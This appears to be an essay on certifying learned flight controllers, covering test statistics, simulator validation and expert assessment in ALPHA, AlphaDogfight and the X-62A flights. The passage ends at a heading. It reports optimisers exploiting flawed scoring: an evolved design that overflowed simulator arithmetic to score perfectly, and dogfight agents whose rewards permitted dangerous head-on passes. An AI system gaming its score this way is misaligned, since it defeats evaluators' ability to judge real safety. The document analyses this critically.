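# Certifying learned controllers for safety and predictability from simulator tests and expert judgement

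## What is being certified, and on what evidence

A controller is the part of an aircraft or a traffic-control system that turns information about the current situation into an action, such as moving the elevator or giving an airliner a heading. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand as equations and rules, but a learned controller gets its rule from training. Military and civil programmes now train such controllers to fly fighters, intercept drones and keep aircraft apart. They judge these controllers largely by running them many times in a simulator and asking experienced pilots, air traffic controllers or instructors to assess them. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. It is far from obvious that simulator runs and expert opinion can support such a finding for software whose rules no engineer wrote.

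### How training produces a controller

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, set out the standard form. At each time step the agent (the controller acting in a simulator or an aircraft) observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward r. The world then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

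r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) trains a neural network to fly a small fixed-wing drone that intercepts other drones. The network takes in 114 numbers, including the target's estimated position, the closing speed and the drone's own orientation, and outputs four: throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. Each simulated episode ends when the drone comes within three metres of the target, misses it, loses sight of it, stalls, leaves the permitted airspace or runs out of time. The drone earns reward for closing the distance, keeping the target near the centre of the camera image and intercepting it, with a larger bonus for intercepting it sooner. It loses reward for spinning fast, jerky commands, losing the target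 and flying close to a stall. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that connect inputs to outputs, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. As the success rate rises, the task gets harder, with faster targets, wind and camera dropouts.

Nobody specifies how to intercept a drone, so the designers learn how the policy behaves by watching it. This policy swung the rudder back and forth aggressively, both in the simulator and later in the air, although nothing in the reward function specifically rewarded that. Every policy in the project started at full throttle. The one that eventually flew also cut the throttle after losing its target for a while, but it did this only after the designers had lowered the reward for quick interceptions and raised the reward for keeping the target in view.

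An inspector can read the rules in a hand-written controller. Gorton and colleagues give an example from air combat: if an enemy is in pursuit and close, perform a jink (a sudden evasive turn). The inspector can check what happens in each branch and trace a bad manoeuvre to the line that caused it. The code of a neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, in which a single weight means nothing by itself. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) point out in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* that the combination of weights determines the action, which people find hard to grasp. They make an exception for problems with few enough states to list in a table, where an inspector can look up the action for every state. Speed, attitude and position vary continuously, so a controller that works on them directly has no complete table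 to inspect.

### Performance, safety and predictability

A certificate could concern any of three properties. Performance means that the controller does its job, such as winning the fight. Safety means that it causes no unacceptable harm. Predictability means that people can foresee what it will do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. They apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes, so a controller can be predictable and still perform badly or cause harm.

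A learned controller can perform well and be fairly predictable, yet be very unsafe. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports 64,000 simulated four-drone races between controllers trained in different ways. Those trained alone on the track, with no information about other drones, had the fastest average lap (4.93 seconds) and the largest share of first places. They also crashed the most and failed to finish most of their races. When four copies of one such controller raced each other in a separate test, they all chose the same racing line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%. The copies were still fairly predictable, since anyone who had watched one fly alone would know where the other three would go.

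The US Department of Defense (DoD) treats safety and predictability as separate properties in its testing manual for AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual directs testers to evaluate effectiveness, system safety and how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. The December 2024 version does not apply to reinforcement learning, which the department deferred until test procedures for it mature.

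### Approving the simulator

A certificate covers the controller, but if the evidence for it comes from a simulator, someone must also validate and accredit the simulator. Validation means checking how closely the simulator matches the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an authority's official decision to accept the simulator's results as evidence for that purpose. DoD's (2024) instruction on modelling and simulation ties both to a "specific intended use", so approval for one use does not carry over to another.

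The restriction matters in practice. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the racing drones that a team from Delft University of Technology used to beat three human world champions in 2025. The team's simulator predicted real completion times closely but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model the errors a drone makes when it estimates its position from camera images. Those errors caused some of the real crashes. Given that record, one could reasonably accept the simulator as evidence about speed but not about safety.

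The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in its simulator and in the real system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports the gap for one task, in which small drones followed a sequence of commands. Every controller completed the sequence in real flight, but a tracking-error measure that gives more weight to late errors was 35 to 60% higher than in simulation.

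### Four inferences

A certificate based on simulation and expert opinion depends on four inferences:

1. from the runs that somebody sampled to all the runs the simulator could produce;
2. from the simulator to the aircraft;
3. from the tested conditions to unseen scenarios, meaning situations that appeared in neither training nor testing;
4. from an expert's approval to safe behaviour.

They can fail separately, and the mathematics of testing deals properly only with sampling.

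### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose that each test ends in a pass or a failure, that every test has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that no outcome affects another. The probability that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean record became surprising? If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

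p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test series. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the term 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n and the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the "Rule of Three". *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020), a paper on summarising data streams, also uses the name.

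| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 27 | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. An AI agent beat an F-16 pilot in all five fights of the simulated AlphaDogfight contest in 2020, but this result is compatible with an agent that would lose nearly half of such fights. A requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without one to demonstrate in this way.

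Even these numbers hold only under assumptions that a test programme can easily break. The formula above assumes that every run has the same probability of failure, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as the simple approach. An equally important assumption is that the runs are independent. Three thousand runs that differ only by a trace of wind are close to one run repeated 3,000 times, so n in the formula should be much smaller than 3,000.

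The controller must also stay the same. Retraining can change how the whole network relates inputs to actions, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a retrained controller is a new model, which needs a new certificate if its use is safety-critical. After retraining, n in the bound therefore returns to zero.

Selecting one controller from many causes a less visible problem. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies and report on the one that intercepted targets in real flight. That is reasonable for showing that interception is possible, but not for certifying a controller. If 120 controllers each fail 45% of the time and each takes five tests, about six will pass all five by luck. A developer who presents one of those six has a clean record that means very little. The remedy is to pick the controller first and then test it on fresh runs.

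Finally, the tests must come from the same conditions as use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires the probability of generating a given test case to equal the probability of that case in real operation. Engineers call the distribution of cases in real operation the operational profile. One can estimate it from flight records for an airliner's cruise, but for a fighter it depends on what an enemy will decide to do, and I doubt that anyone has a trustworthy version. A more modest option is to make claims only about a stated region of conditions. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, do this by alternating training with statistical checks over an explicit operating region. For a simulated quadrotor, the safe region they found was 224 times the size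 of the one that mathematical proof could certify.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

More test runs do not correct a mistake in the simulator. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes random error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which stays the same regardless of the number of samples. The zero-failure bound accounts only for random error.

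Training makes the problem worse, because a search for high scores also finds cases where the simulator's scores are high by mistake. Simulated evolution, a different search method, has the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 case in which a researcher named Feldt used it to design a mechanism for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Designs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which counted as no stress on the aircraft or pilot. More landings in the same simulator would not have revealed the error.

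The standard defence is to compare the simulator with live data. The DoD simulation manual requires live tests under conditions that match the simulated ones, and it forbids validating a simulator with the data its builders used to fit it. Such comparisons can expose mundane differences. In the interceptor drone's early flights, its network received measurements 10 to 20 times a second, whereas in training it had received them 40 to 50 times a second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues count matching the two rates among their key insights.

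### From tested conditions to unseen scenarios

In the interceptor's simulator, every successful episode ended at interception, so training never included what came next. In real flight, when the drone flew through a virtual target, a position that software fed to it as if the camera had seen something there, it manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back into view. The interception rate, however high, gave no information about what the drone would do after interception.

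Performance can also decline more gradually. Geles and colleagues trained their safest controllers in races of up to four drones. These controllers completed about 90% of the race distance with four drones, and the figure fell gradually to 56% with eight. Someone who had measured races of five and six drones could have roughly predicted that decline. The DoD simulation manual permits this general kind of extrapolation where physical law or other well-established knowledge supports it, provided that analysts quantify the uncertainty. Such support is hard to find for a learned controller, because physics limits what the airframe can do in a new situation but does not determine which commands the network will send.

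### From an expert's approval to safe behaviour

Expert judgement often substitutes for missing data. The same manual lists expert review as one alternative when testers have no live data for a quantitative comparison. An expert assessor, meaning a qualified pilot, human controller or instructor who grades a learned controller's behaviour, can notice a poor habit that no metric records.

An instructor who passes a human student after a handful of flights is also relying on long experience with other students. The instructor has seen how people who fly like this tend to behave later, in weather and emergencies that the test did not include. Nobody has comparable experience with learned controllers, whose errors need not resemble a person's. In the interceptor's first engagement with a real target, the operators saw a detection on the camera feed, took it for the target drone and switched the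 controller on. The interceptor flew normally, but it was chasing a bird or some other aircraft.

Qualities that reassure an assessor can also mislead. *On Your Own* (2025) reports races between a fast autonomous drone and a champion pilot in which the drone crashed four times, three times by colliding with its opponent. The paper describes the drone as consistent, "even to a fault", and the human as more adaptable. An assessor who watched only a solo test flight would have counted that consistency in the drone's favour.

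Programmes can have several assessors grade the same performance and measure how closely their grades match, which is called inter-rater agreement. High agreement rules out one person's whim, but the same smooth flying may have reassured all of them. Testing whether the grades predict safety would mean comparing them with what the controllers did afterwards, including controllers that the experts approved and that then failed.

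## Simulated dogfights won against expert pilots: ALPHA and AlphaDogfight

The best-known evidence for learned controllers in air combat comes from simulated fights in which software beat expert pilots. In October 2015, a program named ALPHA repeatedly shot down a retired US Air Force colonel. In August 2020, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0 in front of an online audience. Both pilots also gave expert assessments of the software they fought, and both were impressed.

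### How ALPHA chose its actions

*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, which the company Psibernetix built with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. ALPHA controls a group of uncrewed fighters using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a target at 38 miles might count as 60% near and 40% far, rather than simply as near because it is inside a 40-mile cutoff. The controller blends the outputs of all the rules that apply. The rules read like sentences. One example in the paper fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the accuracy of the mission's shots is very high.

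A fuzzy controller normally needs a rule for every combination of inputs. ALPHA took in more than 150 inputs, and with three labels for each, such as near, medium and far, the number of rules would have 72 digits. The designers therefore split the problem into a tree of small rule sets. One branch rates how much danger each aircraft is in. Its first rule set estimates a threat's effective range from distance and altitude, and its second combines that range with the threat's bearing and turn rate to give a score from 0 to 100%. Other branches use the score to plan evasive manoeuvres and choose tactics. The designers acknowledge in the paper that the tree may miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

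A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, then tuned the rules. Reilly (2016) explains in *Beyond video games* that the process started with many random versions of ALPHA, which fought a version that people had tuned by hand. The software combined the settings of the highest-scoring versions to make a new generation, and repeated the cycle. A version's score rose with kills and fell with missed shots and lost aircraft. It also fell continuously with the danger rating of each aircraft, so a version that won from a safe distance outscored one that won after narrow escapes. This tuning makes ALPHA a learned controller, though it did not use reinforcement learning and some of its content came directly from pilots.

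### Gene Lee's verdict

The fights took place in AFSIM, an Air Force simulation framework, with generic models of aircraft, radars and missiles. In the mission the paper analyses, ALPHA controls four red fighters against two blue ones. The two sides start 54 nautical miles apart and fight beyond visual range. Blue has longer-range missiles and support from a radar aircraft. ALPHA received noisy data from sensors that could fail, but not the number of enemy aircraft.

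Gene Lee, the retired colonel, had graduated from the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School and taught enemy tactics to its pilots. He easily beat the laboratory's previous controller, but he failed to score a kill against the mature ALPHA in repeated attempts, and it shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. He told Reilly that it seemed aware of his intentions and that long sessions against it left him mentally exhausted.

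The paper never gives the number of engagements, so this is hard to turn into evidence of reliability. It describes two example missions and leaves formal results to later publications. The zero-failure bound depends entirely on the number of engagements. Three without a loss would be compatible with a loss rate of up to 63%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%.

Lee was also not independent. He is one of the paper's six authors, and he helped Psibernetix develop tactics to compensate for red's weaker missiles. According to Reilly, the developers put his advice directly into the rules. That is a sensible way to build a strong opponent, but it meant Lee was partly assessing his own ideas.

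His praise fits ALPHA's job at the time, which was to play the enemy while human pilots trained. A good training opponent should be aggressive and credible. The paper also proposes squadrons that mix crewed aircraft with aircraft flown by ALPHA, and claims that ALPHA would be very easy to have as a teammate. Lee could learn little about ALPHA as a teammate from losing to it. A wingman has to avoid hitting the friendly aircraft beside it and do what that aircraft's pilot expects, and neither came up in fights where the only human was the target.

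### What the ALPHA paper claims about verification

The paper's claim that formal methods can verify ALPHA against safety specifications is more relevant to certification. ALPHA's designers can translate its fuzzy rules into statements of logic. A program called a model checker then looks for any combination of inputs that would break a stated property, for example that no aircraft fires at a target it has not identified as hostile. If no such combination exists, the property holds for every starting condition, which no number of simulated fights could establish.

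But the paper describes the method without reporting any result from it, such as a safety property that ALPHA satisfied. Even a successful proof would cover only the rules, and would still depend on correct sensor inputs and on somebody having thought of the right properties to prove. Nicholas Ernest, who led the project, told Reilly that the aerodynamic and sensor models needed more realism.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

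Four years later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a much larger contest, and the organisers published its rules and scores. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the account by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and ran the events. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in May. The public final lasted three days in August.

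Each fight set one simulated F-16 against another at close range, with guns only. The flight model ran on JSBSim, open-source software that computes how an aircraft responds to its controls. The rest of the rules appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, which describes Lockheed Martin's entry. An agent could set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent by holding it inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

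D = (3000 − d) / 2500 for d between 500 and 3,000, and zero otherwise.

An opponent 2,500 feet away therefore took damage at a rate of 0.2, and one 1,000 feet away at a rate of 0.8. The simulator had no bullets or trigger. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero. Flying below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground, could also reduce its health to zero. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

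### Self-play and Elo ratings

The laboratory gave the teams opponents of increasing difficulty, from the simplest, which flew straight and level, to the best, which came from self-play. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent trains against earlier versions of itself. The software matched the newest version against a library of past ones, usually choosing the stronger ones. When the newest version won a large enough share of its fights, the software added a copy of it to the library. An agent trained this way always has opponents near its own level, and it cannot succeed by learning to beat only one of them.

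To compare versions, the laboratory used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In the common modern form, a player with rating A who meets a player with rating B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points thus corresponds to odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating rises if the result was better than E and falls if it was worse. DeMay and colleagues note that an accurate rating takes many games.

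An Elo rating measures strength relative to a particular pool of opponents. If no agent in the pool tries a certain manoeuvre, all of them may be helpless against it without this affecting their ratings. A single number also hides differences of style. Lockheed Martin had one network that took cautious shots and another that took aggressive ones. In sets of 100 fights, the cautious network averaged 28 wins against the team's most aggressive agents and 22 against its most defensive ones. The aggressive network averaged 19 wins against the aggressive agents and 22 against the defensive ones.

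### How Lockheed Martin trained its agent

Lockheed Martin's agent combined those two "shooter" networks with a third, which manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent. A fourth network, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would control the aircraft. Each of the three took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. The agent trained first against easy scripted opponents, then against a pool of 30 and copies of itself. It fought more often against the opponents that gave it trouble.

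The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises the sum over time of

r + αH,

where r is the reward and H, the entropy, measures how varied the agent's choice of action is in its current state. The weight α sets how much that variety is worth. The extra term stops the agent from settling too early on the first tactic that works.

An untrained agent wins too rarely to learn from its wins, so the designers added rewards for intermediate achievements, such as pointing at the opponent, a technique called reward shaping. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few recorded fights by each network, and the designers adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. As with ALPHA, the designers used expert judgement to build the controller before any expert tested it.

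The team built 13 versions of the combined agent and ran each through 300 evaluation fights. It entered the version with the largest margin of wins over losses, which won 191 fights and lost 57.

### The scores

| Match in the August 2020 final | Fights | Kills |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI (semifinal) | 20 | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems v. Aurora Flight Sciences (semifinal) | 20 | 17–2 |
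| Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin (final) | 20 | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v. "Banger" | 5 | 5–0 |

Banger is the call sign of an F-16 pilot who has more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports in *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that the five fights were over in ten minutes. Heron's agent had trained for about five weeks, through billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. Banger never got a shot off in any of the five fights. In the first four, the agent shot him down almost as soon as the aircraft met. In the fifth, he survived longer by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of motion and taking the fight down towards the hard deck.

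### What five wins establish

The zero-failure bound for five straight wins is a 45% loss rate, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 34 points and would make a chess player a slight favourite. Heron's final against Lockheed Martin is more informative about how it compares with its opponent than its five wins against Banger are. Heron lost four of the 20 fights in that final, which puts the 95% upper bound on its loss rate at 40%, lower than the bound from the Banger fights.

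Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, as Pope and colleagues report, but it lost to Heron's agent 16–4. A 5–0 result against an expert therefore did not distinguish between two agents of clearly different strength.

The five fights also can't be treated as repetitions of one test, because Banger had watched the agent's earlier matches and changed his tactics as he went. He did best in the last fight. The rules barred Heron's agent from learning during the event. The tenth or twentieth fight would matter most for judging how the agent would do against pilots who had studied it. At two minutes each, the 299 straight wins needed to bring the bound down to 1% would take about ten hours, so simulator time was hardly the obstacle to running more fights.

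All these figures measure losses, which are failures of performance rather than safety. The closest published figure to a safety measure is the number of times an agent flew below the hard deck. The version that Lockheed Martin entered never lost that way in its 300 evaluation fights, which gives an upper bound of 1% per fight. That bound is poor by aviation standards, and it is optimistic because the team chose this version from 13 partly for its results in those same fights. A sister version with one day less training lost three fights by flying below the hard deck.

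Lockheed Martin also found that the same agent could behave differently on different computers. When the team changed the type of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second the differences accumulated, and some wins became losses. The team then cut inputs to six decimal places and outputs to two during training. A certifier therefore has to approve the controller and its processor together, because test results from one machine may not hold on another.

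### What the simulator left out

The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" in Aviation Today (2020), but said no pilot has such information in real combat. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the trials' unrealistic features.

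Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The laboratory had worked with pilots to design a display that would give him the same information as the agent, but he had to read it, while the agent received it as numbers. He felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which spared him physical strain but also deprived him of cues that pilots use. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose team came sixth, says in GTRI (2020) that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have differed in their own environment.

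Pope and colleagues describe JSBSim's aerodynamics as very accurate, and nothing in the trials contradicts that. But Heron's advantage came from precise aim, which depended on the perfect measurements and the simplified gun. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that in many of the fights against Lockheed Martin, both aircraft flew nose to nose and damaged each other. Heron won because its agent flew more smoothly and kept the other aircraft in the cone fractions of a second longer. With real bullets and a noisy radar, that margin might disappear. Rerunning the fights with noise added to the measurements would have been an easy way to test this. Lockheed Martin planned to add imperfect information to its own simulator before moving to real aircraft.

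### The head-on gun attack

Heron's agent typically turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two approached each other, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding.

Peacetime training rules forbid this. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a manual for student pilots, requires them to keep 500 feet from other aircraft, sets a minimum gun range of 1,000 feet and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Another U.S. Navy training text bans gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose because of the danger of a mid-air collision. Aviation Week describes equivalent limits for the trials' F-16s, which were not to pass within 500 feet or shoot from more than 135 degrees, apparently the same angle measured from the tail. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme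 for DARPA, said both aircraft "were violating routinely". In a real training flight, the U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the rulebook in force that month, would have required the pilots to break off once inside the minimum range.

An assessor who counted every such pass as a failure would therefore have recorded repeated failures in the five-fight match that the controller won 5–0.

Aviation Week points out that these training rules would not apply in combat. Banger argued that they had put him at a disadvantage, because years of obeying them had made him reluctant to take such shots. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots against a real enemy. On that view, the agent had found a good tactic that human pilots avoid out of habit. This is reasonable for an expendable uncrewed aircraft, but less convincing with a pilot on board. The Center for Public Integrity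 notes that someone who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris, and the contest's rules did not penalize this. In any case, a prototype does nearly all its flying in peacetime, near crewed aircraft.

Lockheed Martin's published rewards show how training can lead to this behaviour without anyone asking for it. Let θ be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, both divided by 180 degrees. The network that learned to get behind its opponent received a reward for position of

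(θ − 2)·S(φ) − θ + 1,

where S rises steeply from 0 to 1 as φ passes one half. If the agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, θ and φ are both 0 and the reward is 1. If the two are nose to nose, θ is 0 but φ is 1, and the reward is −1. For the two shooter networks, the designers replaced this term with −θ^(4/9). That is zero in both cases, so a head-on approach costs no more than one from behind. Pope and colleagues say that these networks learned to attack from all sides, including head on, because their reward did not depend on φ.

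The shooters also gained reward for holding the opponent in their cone and lost reward for being in the opponent's. In a symmetrical head-on pass, the gain and loss roughly cancel, and the aircraft with the steadier aim earns a net reward. Only the network that got behind its opponent had a penalty for flying too close. That penalty applied during a chase, to prevent overshooting, and had almost no effect in a head-on pass.

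The rewards followed the contest's scoring, which did not penalise near misses, so this was not a programming mistake. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that the designers did not intend, but here an agent that optimised the score alone would also have had no reason to keep its distance.

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for passing too close, and Heron's experience with the hard deck suggests that targeted training can work. In earlier trials, its agents had flown into the deck in almost half of defensive situations, so the team focused on eliminating this for the final. When Banger tried to exploit the old weakness in the fifth fight, the agent stayed above the limit. But Heron knew about that hazard because its agents kept crashing. In a simulator that does not penalize near misses or debris, an agent can fly dangerously for billions of fights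 without lowering its score.

### What the organisers wanted from the trials

DeMay and colleagues call the contest a risk-reduction effort for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, and DARPA did not present it as a safety test. It was meant to find out whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight, whether unconventional companies would take part, and whether a competition would speed up development. The answer to all three was yes, but none of them required evidence about safe behaviour. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek says the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect, and he describes the simulation as a "limited environment". He had told Aviation Today that the trials were about increasing trust in AI, whichever side won.

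This is a fair answer to the objection that five fights prove little. It is a weaker answer to a worry about trust, because people who respect an agent's marksmanship can easily start to credit it with qualities that nobody tested. Banger told Aviation Week that it would be dishonest of him to distrust the agent's fine control or its ability to achieve kills, and he claimed nothing more for it. Some officials went further. The Center for Public Integrity quotes DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, as saying that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. He said this in the speech that opened the final, before any agent had fought Banger.

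In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, his slides for a defence-industry conference, Javorsek (2021) called it "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. But he also listed verification, validation and safety among the remaining challenges. He proposed building trust through increasingly realistic experiments, first with small drones and then with full-size jets. This path later led to AI agents flying a real fighter, the X-62A.

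## AI agents flying a real fighter: the X-62A tests

The Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) skipped the small-drone stage that Javorsek had planned between the simulator and a full-size jet. In December 2022, a little over two years after AlphaDogfight, ACE's agents took control of the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies for research at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Using this aircraft saved the programme a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents came from three companies, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, and from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

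### The aircraft and its safety pilots

The X-62A, also called VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft and take commands from an AI agent. An ordinary F-16 has an unstable airframe, so the pilot does not move the control surfaces directly. Instead, a flight computer interprets the pilot's stick movements and works out how each surface should move. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the ACE agents took the pilot's place, commanding the stick, rudder and throttle, while conventional flight control software kept the aircraft stable.

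Two pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the agent at any moment. Kohler's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), says that high risk and the lack of such independent control had previously kept machine learning out of this role. The safety pilots and the aircraft's automatic safety trips let the school fly controllers that nobody had shown to be safe. An uneventful flight is therefore evidence about the safety of the agent, pilots and trips together, and weaker evidence about the agent alone.

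### Qualifying for flight

Each agent first flew a simulated aircraft in software-in-the-loop tests. It then ran on real aircraft equipment in hardware-in-the-loop tests, with the flight still simulated. The hardware tests can expose faults in timing or arithmetic, such as the rounding differences that turned some of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight wins into losses. The agents then flew the X-62A, first against simulated opponents and later against a real one.

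The agents that had beaten human pilots in simulation had not yet learned to follow safety rules, Defense News reports in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). These included combat training rules and the structural limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that developers added the structural limits before the live flights.

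In a case study, Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company published the standards that its agents had to meet before live flight:

- a kill in more than 90% of the fights that the agent started on offence;
- a death in fewer than 10% of the fights that it started on defence;
- almost no breaches of the "knock-it-off" criteria, the limits that end a practice fight if, for example, an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet or comes within 1,000 feet of another.

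Shield AI also scored the agents on smooth control, efficient use of g-forces and accurate gunnery.

The two percentages measure performance. The company can estimate them very precisely, at least for the opponents in its simulator, because its agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day. The safety standard of "near-zero" violations is less exact. It could mean one violation in a thousand fights or one in a million, and the difference would matter a great deal to a certifier.

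### Twenty-one flights

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared these flights with one of the laboratory's own programmes, whose agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that the agents were in control for more than 17 hours. More flights followed in April 2023.

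For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16. It flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally head on. In the head-on passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, described this as the rate of closure, though some press reports took it for the speed of each jet. At that rate, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would hit in just over a second.

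Kohler gives the official totals as 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent. Breaking Defense reports in *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* that DARPA went further in a video, stating that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

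Officials withheld the win–loss record for reasons of national security. Hefron said that the aim was to show that such agents could be tested safely, and that asking who won largely missed this point. The missing record matters little for certification, because wins measure performance rather than safety. The official accounts also omit details that would be more useful, including how many separate engagements the agents flew, how close they came to their limits, and whether the automatic trips ever disconnected them.

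If a disconnection by a safety pilot counts as a failure, 21 flights without one give a 95% upper bound of 13% on the failure rate per flight. This bound is generous because the flights differed in their tasks and opponents and involved several agents. The closest head-on passes also kept twice the separation that Shield AI's criteria required. That was prudent, but it means the flights provide little evidence of how an agent behaves close to the 1,000-foot limit.

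### What the pilots corrected

After each flight, test pilots and Shield AI's engineers discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how it had handled unpredictable opponents, and whether the pilots could anticipate what it would do. The engineers then changed the agent before the next flight, a cycle they call "fly-fix-fly".

In early flights, the pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. A fast approach leaves little time to aim or room to turn away. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closure rate to distance from the target. The engineers built this constraint into training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, though it gives no figures.

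This example shows what expert assessors can contribute. The agent presumably met the entry standards before it flew, yet the pilots noticed a fault in the air. As with the head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight, an agent could score well while flying in a way that experienced pilots would not accept. But finding one fault does not show how many others the pilots missed. They could judge only the situations they saw, and a retrained agent might behave differently in others.

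Hefron, who flew in the X-62A himself, told Aerospace America that flying with an AI agent was like flying with a student, because "you don't always know what's going through the student's mind". But the test pilots had only a few weeks' experience with such agents, which changed from flight to flight.

### Measuring trust in a jet trainer

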